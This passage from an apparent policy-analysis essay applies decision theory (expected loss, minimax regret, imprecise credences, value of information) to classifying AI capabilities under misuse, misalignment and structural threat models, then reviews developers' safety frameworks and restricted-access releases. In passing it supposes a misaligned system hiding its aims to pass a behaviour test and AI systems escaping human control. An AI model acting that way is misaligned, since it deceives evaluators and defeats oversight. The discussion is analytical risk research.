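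When misalignment is the wrong account, advancing has an average loss of (28 + 2 × 36)/3 = 33.3 points, and holding back has an average loss of (8 + 2 × 32)/3 = 24 points. The expected losses are therefore:

- advance: 60*m* + 33.3(1 − *m*)
- hold back: 76*m* + 24(1 − *m*)

The expected increase and reduction in risk are equal when 9.33(1 − *m*) = 16*m*, so *m* = 9.33/25.33, or 36.8%. The capability is risk-reducing above that credence and risk-increasing below it. The 40% in the running example is only about 3 percentage points above that threshold.

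The choice among all three options is less sensitive to changes in *m*. Audited access has an expected loss of 66*m* + 26.7(1 − *m*), so it is the best option when *m* is between 21.1% and 52.6%. Holding back is best when *m* is lower, and advancing is best when it is higher.

Under majority voting, the misuse and structural delegates both oppose advancing the capability, so advance wins only if the credence in misalignment is above 50%. Averaging and voting therefore disagree only when that credence is between 36.8% and 50%, as it is in the running example.

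Keeping the ratio fixed leaves out another way the classification can change. Advance has a smaller expected loss than hold back when 20 × (credence in misuse) + 4 × (credence in structural catastrophe) is less than 16 × (credence in misalignment). If misalignment stays at 0.4 and some credence moves from structural catastrophe to misuse, the classification changes from advance to hold back once misuse passes 0.25. So two people who both give misalignment 0.4 can disagree about the label because one gives misuse 0.2 and the other gives it 0.26.

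### Changing the losses

The table below shows what would reverse each rule's classification when the only options are advance and hold back. The credence column uses the 1 to 2 ratio again. The last three columns keep the original credences and multiply every loss under one threat model by the same number.

| Rule | Original classification | Reverses if credence in misalignment is | Reverses if misalignment losses are multiplied by | Reverses if misuse losses are multiplied by | Reverses if structural losses are multiplied by |
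|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Risk-reducing | below 36.8% | less than 0.875 | more than 1.2 | more than 1.5 |
| Worst-case rule | Risk-reducing | never | less than 0.474 | more than 2.71 | more than 2.11 |
| Minimax regret | Risk-increasing | never | more than 1.25 | less than 0.8 | never |
| Majority vote | Risk-increasing | above 50% | never | never | never |

For example, if we multiply the misalignment losses by *k*, the expected losses become 24*k* + 20 for advance and 30.4*k* + 14.4 for hold back, which are equal at *k* = 0.875. Under minimax regret, the largest regret from holding back becomes 16*k*, which exceeds the largest regret from advancing, 20, when *k* is above 1.25. The worst-case rule reverses only when the loss from holding back under misalignment, 76*k*, is less than the structural loss from advancing, 36.

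The worst-case rule and minimax regret need no credences, but they still depend on probabilities, because every loss is a probability times a severity. If all the catastrophes are of full severity, *k* = 1.25 means that the chance of catastrophe under misalignment is 7.5% with the capability and 9.5% without it, instead of 6% and 7.6%. A decision-maker who adopted minimax regret to avoid defending a credence would still have to defend using 6% and 7.6% rather than 7.5% and 9.5%.

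Votes, like Nash bargains, don't change when the stakes change, but they are very sensitive to an effect whose direction is uncertain. If the structural loss from advancing were 31 points instead of 36, all 40 structural delegates would switch sides, turning a 60 to 40 majority for holding back into an 80 to 20 majority for advancing.

Multiplying a whole column is also a lenient test, since it assumes that someone who overestimates one loss overestimates the neighbouring loss by the same proportion. A smaller error can reverse a verdict if it affects only one cell. For example, the expected-loss verdict reverses if the loss from holding back under misalignment is below 74 points instead of 76 and nothing else changes. That is the difference between a 7.6% and a 7.4% chance of catastrophe, which no forecaster could credibly claim to tell apart.

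The best action is much less sensitive to the estimates than the label is. When audited access is available, it has the smallest expected loss as long as the multiplier is between 0.4 and 1.67 for misalignment, between 0.43 and 3 for misuse, or below 7 for structural catastrophe. Minimax regret also selects it for any misalignment multiplier between 0.375 and 3.33. The exception is the worst-case rule, which selects audited access only if the misalignment multiplier is between about 0.43 and 0.55.

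### Credences as a range

Someone who can't say whether their credence in misalignment is 35% or 40% can't say which side of the break-even point they are on. One response is to represent their beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks why anyone's credence that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 and not 0.75001. Defenders of imprecise probabilities often describe the set as a committee whose members each hold an exact credence compatible with the evidence.

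Suppose the committee members' credences in misalignment range from 20% to 60%, with misuse and structural catastrophe still in the ratio 1 to 2. Members with a credence below 36.8% would hold the capability back, and those above it would advance it. If audited access is available, each of the three options is best for some members.

This differs from spreading one's confidence evenly over the range, which would give an average credence of 40% and lead back to expected loss. Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, make the point with a robot that drops 1,000 cupcakes down a flight of stairs on the way to a banquet. Either one or ten cupcakes have broken, depending on the height of the stairs, and the customer will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the box and check, at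 a cost. If it treats the two heights as equally likely, checking is best. If it gives either height a probability of 51%, it should instead continue or go back, depending on which height is more likely. Halpern and Leung ask what could justify any one of these choices when the robot has no idea how high the stairs are.

Checking is a much more fragile compromise than audited access. On the figures given, it is best only when the probability of the lower stairs is between 49.99% and 50.01%, whereas audited access is best over a band more than 31 percentage points wide. The middle option, as well as the range, therefore affects how much the choice of a precise credence matters.

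Being undecided in this sense also differs from being indifferent. Someone with a credence of exactly 36.8% is indifferent between advance and hold back, so the slightest improvement to either would settle the choice. With a range of 20% to 60%, even cutting every loss from advancing by a full point would leave the choice unsettled, because credences at the low end would still favor holding back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this insensitivity to small improvements distinguishes incomparable options from equally good ones.

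### Three rules for a range

The strictest rule is to prefer one option to another only if its expected loss is smaller at every credence in the range. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, calls an option maximal if no other option is preferred to it. With a range of 20% to 60%, all three options are maximal, so the rule doesn't classify the capability. It would classify the capability as risk-reducing if the bottom of the range rose above 36.8%.

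This test requires comparing the expected losses at each credence, because one option can be better throughout even when the ranges of expected loss overlap. With credences from 40% to 60%, the expected loss runs from 44.0 to 49.3 points for advance and from 44.8 to 55.2 for hold back. Advance is still better at every credence, because a change in credence moves both losses in the same direction. Troffaes notes that comparing whole ranges eliminates fewer options, but it takes less computation and can be useful for removing the worst ones early.

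A related test, E-admissibility, keeps only the options that are best at some credence in the range. The two tests always agree when there are two options but can differ when there are more. Suppose auditing were so expensive that it added 2.5 points under every threat model. At every credence, either advance or hold back would then beat audited access, so it would fail E-admissibility. But neither would beat it across the whole range, so it would remain maximal. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues study this weakness of comparing options two at a time in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*.

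Requiring agreement can mean missing a guaranteed gain when decisions come one after another. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and is offered two bets in turn. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each bet alone might be good or bad, so the person may refuse both, although taking both guarantees a gain of 5.

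The same thing can happen with two capabilities. Suppose a developer is also considering autonomous cyber defence, in which AI systems block attacks without waiting for human permission. Suppose too that advancing it removes 21 points of loss under misuse and 5 under structural catastrophe, but adds 14 under misalignment (these figures are also invented). Over the range from 20% to 60%, the committee is divided about this capability as well. But advancing it together with faithful instruction-following lowers the loss under all three threat models, by 1, 2 and 1 points. A developer who holds back whatever the committee can't agree on would miss that improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports replies to Elga, including that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets, and that a reasonable rule may permit a refusal without recommending it. Considering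 the capabilities together would avoid the problem here, as it did in bargaining.

The other two rules always produce a ranking. One selects the option with the smallest maximum expected loss over the range, and the other selects the option with the smallest maximum expected regret. An option's expected regret is its expected loss minus that of the best option at the same credence.

| Option | Expected loss at 20% | Expected loss at 60% | Largest expected loss | Largest expected regret |
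|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 38.7 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 4.3 |
| Hold back | 34.4 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 5.9 |
| Audited access | 34.5 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 0.9 |

The rule based on the largest expected loss selects advance. Decision theorists call it Γ-maximin, or maxmin expected utility when they state it in terms of gains. Anderson and Zachary describe it as linking two familiar rules. It becomes the expected-loss rule if the range shrinks to one set of credences, and the ordinary worst-case rule if the range includes every possible set.

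In this example, every expected loss rises with the credence in misalignment, so each is largest at the top of the range. The rule therefore gives the same answer as a decision-maker whose credence is exactly 60%. The bottom of the range doesn't affect the answer. A range from 0% to 37% would also make the capability risk-reducing, although holding back is better at almost every credence in that range.

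The rule can also select an option that is never best. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 2.35 whatever happens, and it has the best worst case of the available bets, even though at every probability in the range some other bet is better. Choosing at random between two of those other bets, with chances of 20% and 80%, would pay an average of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

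Minimising the largest expected regret selects audited access, which is never more than 0.9 points worse than the best option. Advance ranks above hold back, so the capability is risk-reducing. Ordinary minimax regret gave the opposite classification because it allowed for full credence in misuse. With at least 20% on misalignment and the usual ratio between the others, the credence in misuse can't exceed 27%, so the 20-point regret from advancing under misuse counts for much less.

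Even a vague judgement about credences can have this effect. Anderson and Zachary suggest restricting the probabilities by statements such as "this scenario is at least as likely as that one". Suppose everyone agrees only that misuse is the least likely of the three threat models. If advance and hold back are the only options, the largest expected regret would then be 4 points for advance and 16 for hold back, so the capability would be risk-reducing under a regret rule.

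When there are only two options, the regret rule gives the same answer as averaging with the midpoint of the range as the credence. The midpoint of 20% and 60% is 40%, which is above the break-even. If the lower limit were 10%, the midpoint would be 35%, which is below the break-even, and the capability would be classified as risk-increasing. A decision-maker who finds a credence of 40% hard to defend can use the regret rule, but will then have to defend 20% and 60% as the limits of the range.

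Halpern and Leung object to sharp limits for a similar reason. It seems odd to count a credence of 60% fully and ignore one of 61%. They propose giving each probability in the set a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplying the expected regret at that probability by its weight. They measure regret against the best option under each threat model rather than at each credence. This gives largest expected regrets of 7.5 for advance, 4.7 for audited access and 9.6 for hold back, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The weights can also decide the classification. If the set contained just two credences, 20% with a weight of 1 and 60% with a lower weight, hold back would rank above advance once the lower weight fell below about 0.78.

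The weights help when evidence arrives. In the cupcake story, a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, which is much more likely if one cupcake has broken than if ten have. But if each hypothesis fixes the number of broken cupcakes, updating each one separately without weights leaves both in the set and favors neither. Under Halpern and Leung's method, the weight on the ten-cupcake hypothesis would fall from 1 to about 0.39.

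If several options survive and the decision-maker must present a short list, *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) offers rules that use regret to select a limited number of them. One simple way to shorten the list here is to keep the pair with the smallest worst-case regret, assuming someone can choose between the two later. That pair is advance and audited access. Whatever the credence turns out to be, one of them is within about 0.1 points of the best option.

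The width of the range matters under all of these rules. Dominitz and Manski cite a "law of decreasing credibility", under which stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. A range of 38% to 42% would produce a unanimous label, but few people would believe so narrow a range. Widening it to 20% to 60% makes it easier to believe but leaves the committee divided.

### The value of learning which threat model is right

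A decision-maker who could learn which threat model was right before choosing would hold back under misuse and structural catastrophe and advance under misalignment. With the original credences, their expected loss would be 0.2 × 8 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 32 = 38.4 points. Without that information, the better of advancing and holding back has an expected loss of 44.0, so the information is worth 5.6 points, seven times the margin that decides the label. If audited access is also an option, the best expected loss without the information falls to 42.4, and the information is worth 42.4 − 38.4 = 4.0 points.

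All of the value comes from learning whether misalignment is the right account. Distinguishing misuse from structural catastrophe wouldn't then change the choice, since both favour holding back. A funder who wanted research to improve this one decision should fund tests of the misalignment threat model.

No real study would identify the right threat model with certainty. Suppose a study's result is either "misalignment" or "not misalignment", and is right 80% of the time in both cases. The study would be worth 3.2 points with two options and 1.6 with three. If it were right only 60% of the time, it would be worth 0.8 points with two options. With three, it would be worth nothing, because audited access would be the best option whatever the study found.

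Resolving doubts about the losses can be worthless for the same reason. If the misalignment losses were equally likely to be half or one and a half times the figures in the table, learning which would be worth 1.2 points with two options and, again, nothing with three. A compromise option can thus protect a decision-maker from some kinds of ignorance, which lowers the amount worth spending to remove them. The calculation leaves out what is lost by waiting for a study while the developer holds the capability back or audits access to it.

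If someone holds a range of credences, evidence might bring the whole range to the same verdict, and it need not be overwhelming. A result at least 2.4 times as likely under misalignment as under the other threat models would lift the whole range of 20% to 60% above the break-even. A result 2.6 times as likely under the others would push the whole range below it. But a decision-maker who started with a range of 0% to 100% would still have that range after either result, since no ordinary evidence moves a credence of exactly 0 or 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and it is a good reason not to treat total ignorance as the modest starting point.

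The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that new information has, roughly speaking, positive expected value for someone with precise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that imprecise credences weaken this result, because evidence can widen a range of credences no matter what the evidence turns out to be. This is called dilation.

An AI evaluation could divide a committee that had agreed, if its members interpreted the results differently. Suppose every member starts with a 40% credence in misalignment, and a powerful system is about to take a test of good behaviour. Half the members think a pass is twice as likely if misalignment is the right account, because a misaligned system would hide its aims. The other half think a pass is half as likely if misalignment is the right account. If each group reads a fail the opposite way, either result leaves one half of the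 committee at 57% and the other at 25%. Members who had all agreed to advance the capability would now disagree. Each member still has a reason to want the test, given their own interpretation, but it would help the committee more if they first agreed on how to read the result.

### How widely real estimates vary

The thresholds would matter less if real estimates clustered well away from them. To check whether they do, we have to match survey questions to the table, but the matches are rough because the surveys measure somewhat different quantities.

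*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, comes closest to measuring the credence in misalignment. Its three scenarios about misaligned systems taking control can stand for the misalignment column, and the remaining answers can go to the other two columns. The median total for those three scenarios is 50%. If we read this as a credence, it is above 36.8%, so the capability is risk-reducing by expected loss.

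But those answers are shares of the risk, not credences. With the table's losses, and with misuse and structural catastrophe in the usual ratio, a 50% share of the risk corresponds to a 24% credence in misalignment if developers hold the capability back, or 36% if they advance it. Both are below the break-even, so the same survey answer now implies that the capability is risk-increasing. This conversion relies on the table's invented losses.

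Respondents' answers also varied too much for the median to settle the verdict. The middle half of the answers spanned between 15 and 31 percentage points, depending on the scenario, while the entire band in which audited access has the smallest expected loss is about 31 points wide. The published summary gives no such span for the misalignment total. Estimates also changed over time. Since starting work in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered theirs for the scenario in which one hostile system quickly takes over.

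The survey's definition of an AI catastrophe makes the match even less exact. It included catastrophes that humanity could have avoided by developing AI differently, such as a nuclear war that a well-aligned system would have prevented. The researchers said they meant to include such cases but should have told respondents. These are dangers of having too little AI, and they don't belong in any of the table's columns.

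The confidence intervals in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* help show whether the losses could plausibly move far enough to change a verdict. For weapons and cyberattacks, the study's closest category to misuse, the upper end of the interval is 1.31 times the mean. That exceeds the factor of 1.2 at which higher misuse losses reverse the expected-loss verdict. For competitive dynamics, which partially matches structural catastrophe, the upper end of 21.6% is 1.3 times the mean, below the structural threshold of 1.5. These intervals cover uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts' estimates would differ by more.

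The study's comparison between threat models differs more from the table. It puts catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21% and from misalignment at about 17%, whereas in the running example, if developers hold back, misalignment contributes 19 times as much expected loss as misuse. These could be consistent if a typical misuse catastrophe were about a twenty-fourth as severe as a typical misalignment catastrophe, which isn't absurd given the study's $100 billion threshold. But if a misuse catastrophe were a nineteenth as severe, with the rest of the table unchanged, expected loss would favour holding back. Nobody can estimate relative severity that precisely. The researchers caution that their figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in their severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line they use to compare risks.

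The margin also depends on assumptions about future safeguards. In the study, "pragmatic mitigations" reduce catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, from misalignment, and from power centralisation. If we shrink the three matching columns of the loss table in the same proportions, advancing still beats holding back, but the margin falls from 0.8 points to about 0.1. Rounding in the published percentages could account for a difference that small.

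Disagreements about the overall level of risk are much larger, but they may matter less. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of about 167, while all four classifications stay the same only for misalignment multipliers from 0.875 to 1.25. But if the sceptics would lower every loss in the table by the same factor, the options would keep the same order and no classification would change, though the sceptics might care much less about the decision. Their disagreement affects the label only if they doubt some threat models more than others, which an overall probability of catastrophe doesn't show.

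The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert associated rapid AI progress with a fivefold rise in risk by 2100, but the same ambiguity applies because the question didn't separate the threat models. If the increase comes entirely from misalignment, the capability is risk-reducing under both expected loss and minimax regret. If it comes entirely from misuse, the capability is risk-increasing under both. If it applies equally to all three threat models, the two rules still disagree.

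Structural catastrophe has the least data, and its losses may be the easiest to get wrong. Pilditch argues that structural harms feed on one another, so damage that seems steady can accelerate. If losses grow 5% a year faster than estimated, they will pass the threshold of 1.5 times the estimate within nine years. The uncertainty about how severe authoritarian lock-in would be is even larger, at a factor of 100. Even a small part of that could push the multiplier past 1.5, where the label reverses, and then past 7, where holding back replaces audited access as the option with the smallest expected loss.

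## Which rules do AI developers and regulators apply today?

Most AI developers avoid the problem of combining threat models. Their published safety frameworks, which describe what they will check before they train or release a system, cover each danger separately.

### A threshold for each danger

The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had such policies, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy and a few other abilities. Capability is only a rough proxy for risk, but it is much easier to measure.

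The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each of these three areas has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold, and crossing any one threshold is enough to trigger safeguards. In August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI paused internal work on a model called Astra until it met stricter security controls, because the model might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The same month, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

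Anthropic's rule used to be just as clear. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. The current version, 3.3, took effect on 26 May 2026. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes that a rewrite in February introduced Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all of its deployed models. The policy still has separate thresholds for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons, but it now relies more on the argument in each report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the rewrite abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic clarified in April that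 it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, which is weaker than a commitment to do so.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets its "critical capability levels" area by area, and in September 2025 the company added one for harmful manipulation.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must judge whether each risk they identify is acceptable and whether the overall risk is. A model fails if any single risk is unacceptable, so the overall judgement can only make the Code stricter. Companies write their own frameworks to meet the Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*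 is the public summary of one, and OpenAI (2026) said when publishing it that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

### What decision rule is this?

These documents describe thresholds and safeguards, so translating them into decision theory requires interpretation. The closest match is robust satisficing with a separate limit for each danger, so a large improvement under one threat model can't make up for exceeding the limit under another.

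The rule is easy to confuse with the worst-case rule because a single danger can decide the outcome under both. Unlike the worst-case rule, a set of limits may accept several options or none, which leaves the developer to choose on other grounds, such as profit. Both rules give little weight to credence. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less often how likely that harm was. They thought this could make thresholds too strict, because malicious people may never get access to the model, or society may improve its defences.

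The running example shows how much it matters to keep the dangers separate. The table gives the change in expected loss relative to withholding faithful instruction-following, using the usual credences.

| Option | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | +4.0 | −6.4 | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| Audited access | +1.2 | −4.0 | +0.4 | −2.4 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

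Suppose a regulator allows an increase of at most 2 points for each danger. Advancing the capability then fails because it adds more than 2 points under misuse, even though it removes 6.4 points under misalignment. Audited access passes. If the regulator instead limits the total increase to 2 points, all three options pass, and advancing looks better than holding back.

American regulators of rocket launches used to set a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, to simplify licensing, according to Koessler and colleagues. The total risk allowed hardly changed, but a launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the others would have failed under the old rule and passes under the new one. AI developers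 could therefore move to a combined limit without accepting more risk overall. They would first have to measure all the dangers on one scale. That is easier for rockets, where each danger kills people in much the same way, than for AI, where the dangers include bioweapons and dictatorship.

Holding back passes automatically in the table because the limits apply to increases in risk. In the earlier example of robust satisficing, the limits applied to the losses themselves, and holding back exceeded the limit for misalignment. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring increases in risk for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, and total risk for dangers that AI creates, such as systems escaping human control. But even a limit on total risk normally applies to the model a company wants to release. If the company withholds a capability that would have made other people's systems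 safer, the resulting losses don't appear in any assessment. Such a framework can therefore label a capability dangerous in one area, but it can't label it risk-reducing.

Measuring increases also requires a baseline. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the baseline should include AI systems that competitors already offer or are expected to offer soon. If it does, each company's release adds little to the risk, and every company may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. This question is relevant to at least one developer, since the current Responsible Scaling Policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

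### Does structural catastrophe count?

Structural catastrophe counts for very little in today's rules. Their thresholds describe what a single model can do, while structural catastrophe comes from interactions among many models, companies and governments. Persuasion was probably the closest of the older categories, since a system that can manipulate a whole electorate weakens institutions even if no single conversation does serious harm. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. The Code and Google DeepMind's framework do include harmful manipulation, but this covers only a small part of the threat model. For example, obedient AI could replace officials and soldiers without anyone being manipulated.

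The gap also has a more principled reason. Koessler and colleagues say that a risk threshold needs a rule about causation, which at the very least should require that the harm wouldn't have occurred without the model. They suggest that a threshold could cover only first-order effects, counting harm from malicious users but not harm to workers displaced by AI, which keeps the assessment manageable. But structural harms, as Shah and colleagues define them, can't be prevented by changing one person or one system, so a rule that requires one model to be the cause will often exclude them. Several releases could together cause a harm even if each developer correctly reports that its own release made no difference.

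In the running example, ignoring structural catastrophe triples the margin in favour of advancing. So leaving out a danger because nobody can assess it biases the decision, even when the danger is small.

### Where benefits come in

Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly state how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be. For example, a risk threshold could be that a system must not raise the probability of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

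In their scheme, risk includes only harm. Benefits affect how much risk is acceptable, so a more beneficial activity gets a higher threshold. They point out that guidance from other industries often tells people to ignore benefits once risk exceeds the unacceptable level. They interpret this as advice about applying a threshold, and say that whoever defines one should always consider benefits. Considering benefits when the threshold is defined, and not after a model exceeds it, makes it harder for a company to excuse a failed test by claiming large benefits.

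Few regulators have worked out systematically how much benefit justifies how much risk. Maritime regulators are an exception. They estimated the ratio of benefit to deaths in aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and applied it to shipping. They measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues note that this would work badly for AI because revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific advances. Revenue would also almost entirely miss the benefit of reducing catastrophic risk, since the people this protects are not the company's customers.

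Most regulators have copied thresholds from other industries or countries. Many have ended up with the same figure for the risk of one person dying, one in a million a year. They agree much less about large accidents. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, a factor of 100,000.

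Some thresholds are also stricter about large accidents than expected loss alone would require. The Dutch nuclear industry accepts a probability of one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, but only one in 10 million for an accident that kills 100. The permitted probability falls by a factor of 100 when deaths rise by a factor of 10, whereas under expected loss it would fall only by a factor of 10. If AI regulators copied this formula, they would need to decide whether to apply it to extinction, which is so severe that almost no probability would be low enough.

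### Defensive uses of a dangerous capability

A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large training run based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It treats full safety cases as a distant goal because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already makes a structured argument of this kind about misalignment. Its numbered claims include that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. For severe misalignment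 that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it concedes that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The report therefore averages over outcomes within the misalignment threat model but assesses that threat model separately from others.

People who write about safety cases haven't settled how to count defensive uses of a dangerous capability, such as finding security flaws in software. An analyst could subtract the harm defenders prevent from the harm attackers cause, and compare the difference with the threshold. Or the analyst could count only the harm attackers cause, and whoever sets the threshold could make it higher to allow for the defensive benefit.

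Suppose that releasing such a tool adds 3 points of loss through attackers and removes 2 through defenders, and that the threshold is 2 points. The tool fails if the analyst counts only the attackers and passes if the analyst counts both. If the regulator has also raised the threshold to 4 points because the tool is useful for defence, the same benefit counts twice. A tool that added 5 points through attackers and removed 2 would then pass, with a net increase of 3, although the original threshold of 2 would have excluded it. (These figures are invented.)

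Subtracting is closer to what the decision-maker cares about, but it depends on predicting how people will behave, including whether defenders will install fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to make these predictions optimistic. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds reward artificially low estimates. They suggest using outside assessors, or having different people estimate the separate steps of an attack so that no one controls the final figure. OpenAI began something similar in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

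The defensive benefits can be large. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei added that this was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Many of those issues may have been minor, but some could have helped a thief steal the company's models. If so, a capability that raises the risk of misuse also reduced it by helping the company fix them.

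### A little more danger for a lot more help

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a policy that openly allows offsetting. His January 2026 Forethought note, *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, responds to plans to give a single international project a monopoly on the most advanced AI development. He objects that this would block the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones.

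MacAskill considers automated AI research the most worrying capability. Once AI can do all of this research itself, he expects progress to become so fast that easily controlled systems could soon give way to ones that are not, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive. He would therefore give the international project a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a computing-power threshold and aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. So few companies can afford runs of that size that inspectors could watch them closely. Other developers would be free to build everything else, and governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage "artificial wisdom", his term for AI that helps people with forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning, negotiation and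 education.

He admits that the prohibited list might miss something dangerous, and that others might retrain a permitted model until it had prohibited abilities. But he thinks it could be worth increasing the risk from dangerous capabilities "a little" to get more benefit from helpful ones.

That is expected-loss reasoning. But MacAskill gives no figure for "a little", and with margins as small as those in the running example, people would argue about that figure. His lists also contain few capabilities on which threat models conflict. For example, neither list includes faithful instruction-following, although a forecasting system would be of little use without it and it would make a pathogen easier to engineer. The note is more useful as an argument against rules that ignore benefits than as a procedure for classifying capabilities. MacAskill describes it as closer to work in progress than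 Forethought's usual publications and doesn't plan to continue the research.

### Restricted access in practice

Developers vary who gets a capability, which lets them take its benefits into account without changing their thresholds. This corresponds to audited access in the running example.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra in September 2026 but limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group, so reaching the threshold did not automatically mean withholding the whole model.

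The company extended this approach on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed for security work and also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model went first to selected customers in an access tier for authorised security work, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to every approved customer in the tier over the following weeks. Everyone in the tier got the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI had rated High, on the same day. So the rating affected how quickly access widened as well as whether anyone had it.

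OpenAI said it released the model to help researchers find and fix flaws before attackers do, at a time when the company sees more attempts to misuse AI. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, classified as high severity. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. This self-reported figure shows a benefit but doesn't measure how much risk the release added.

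Restricted access suits this capability unusually well. A few people maintain software that many others use, so giving the tool to a small group can secure much of the defensive benefit. The benefit of faithful instruction-following is more spread out, because any powerful system that follows instructions unreliably could cause a catastrophe, so audited access removes only 10 of the 16 points that full release removes under misalignment.

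Anthropic has released one model under two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both versions have the same capabilities, so a customer or regulator couldn't tell from a label on the underlying model how dangerous either one is. Anthropic had explained the reasoning behind such an arrangement in non-binding plans published in October 2024. General users would get the standard safeguards. Because these might obstruct some legitimate work, such as safety testing, the company would adjust them for partners it had vetted for trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use. This vetting would act as a "compensating control" for the weaker safeguards.

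The second criterion takes benefits into account again. Anthropic bases its thresholds on what a model could do in the wrong hands, but vets customers based on what each would do with it. This suggests, though it is again an interpretation, that developers apply separate limits when they classify a capability, then weigh benefits against harms when they decide on access. The weighing is less visible because a company can publish a threshold more easily than its reasons for approving a customer.

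Vetting customers keeps out people with bad intentions, but it does much less about misalignment, where the system itself has aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's Risk Report argues that, for kinds of misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appear only in certain contexts, customers' use is less likely to lead to catastrophe than use inside the company, where access restrictions have no effect. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, praises OpenAI for including misalignment during internal use but finds the proposed safeguards against it inadequate.

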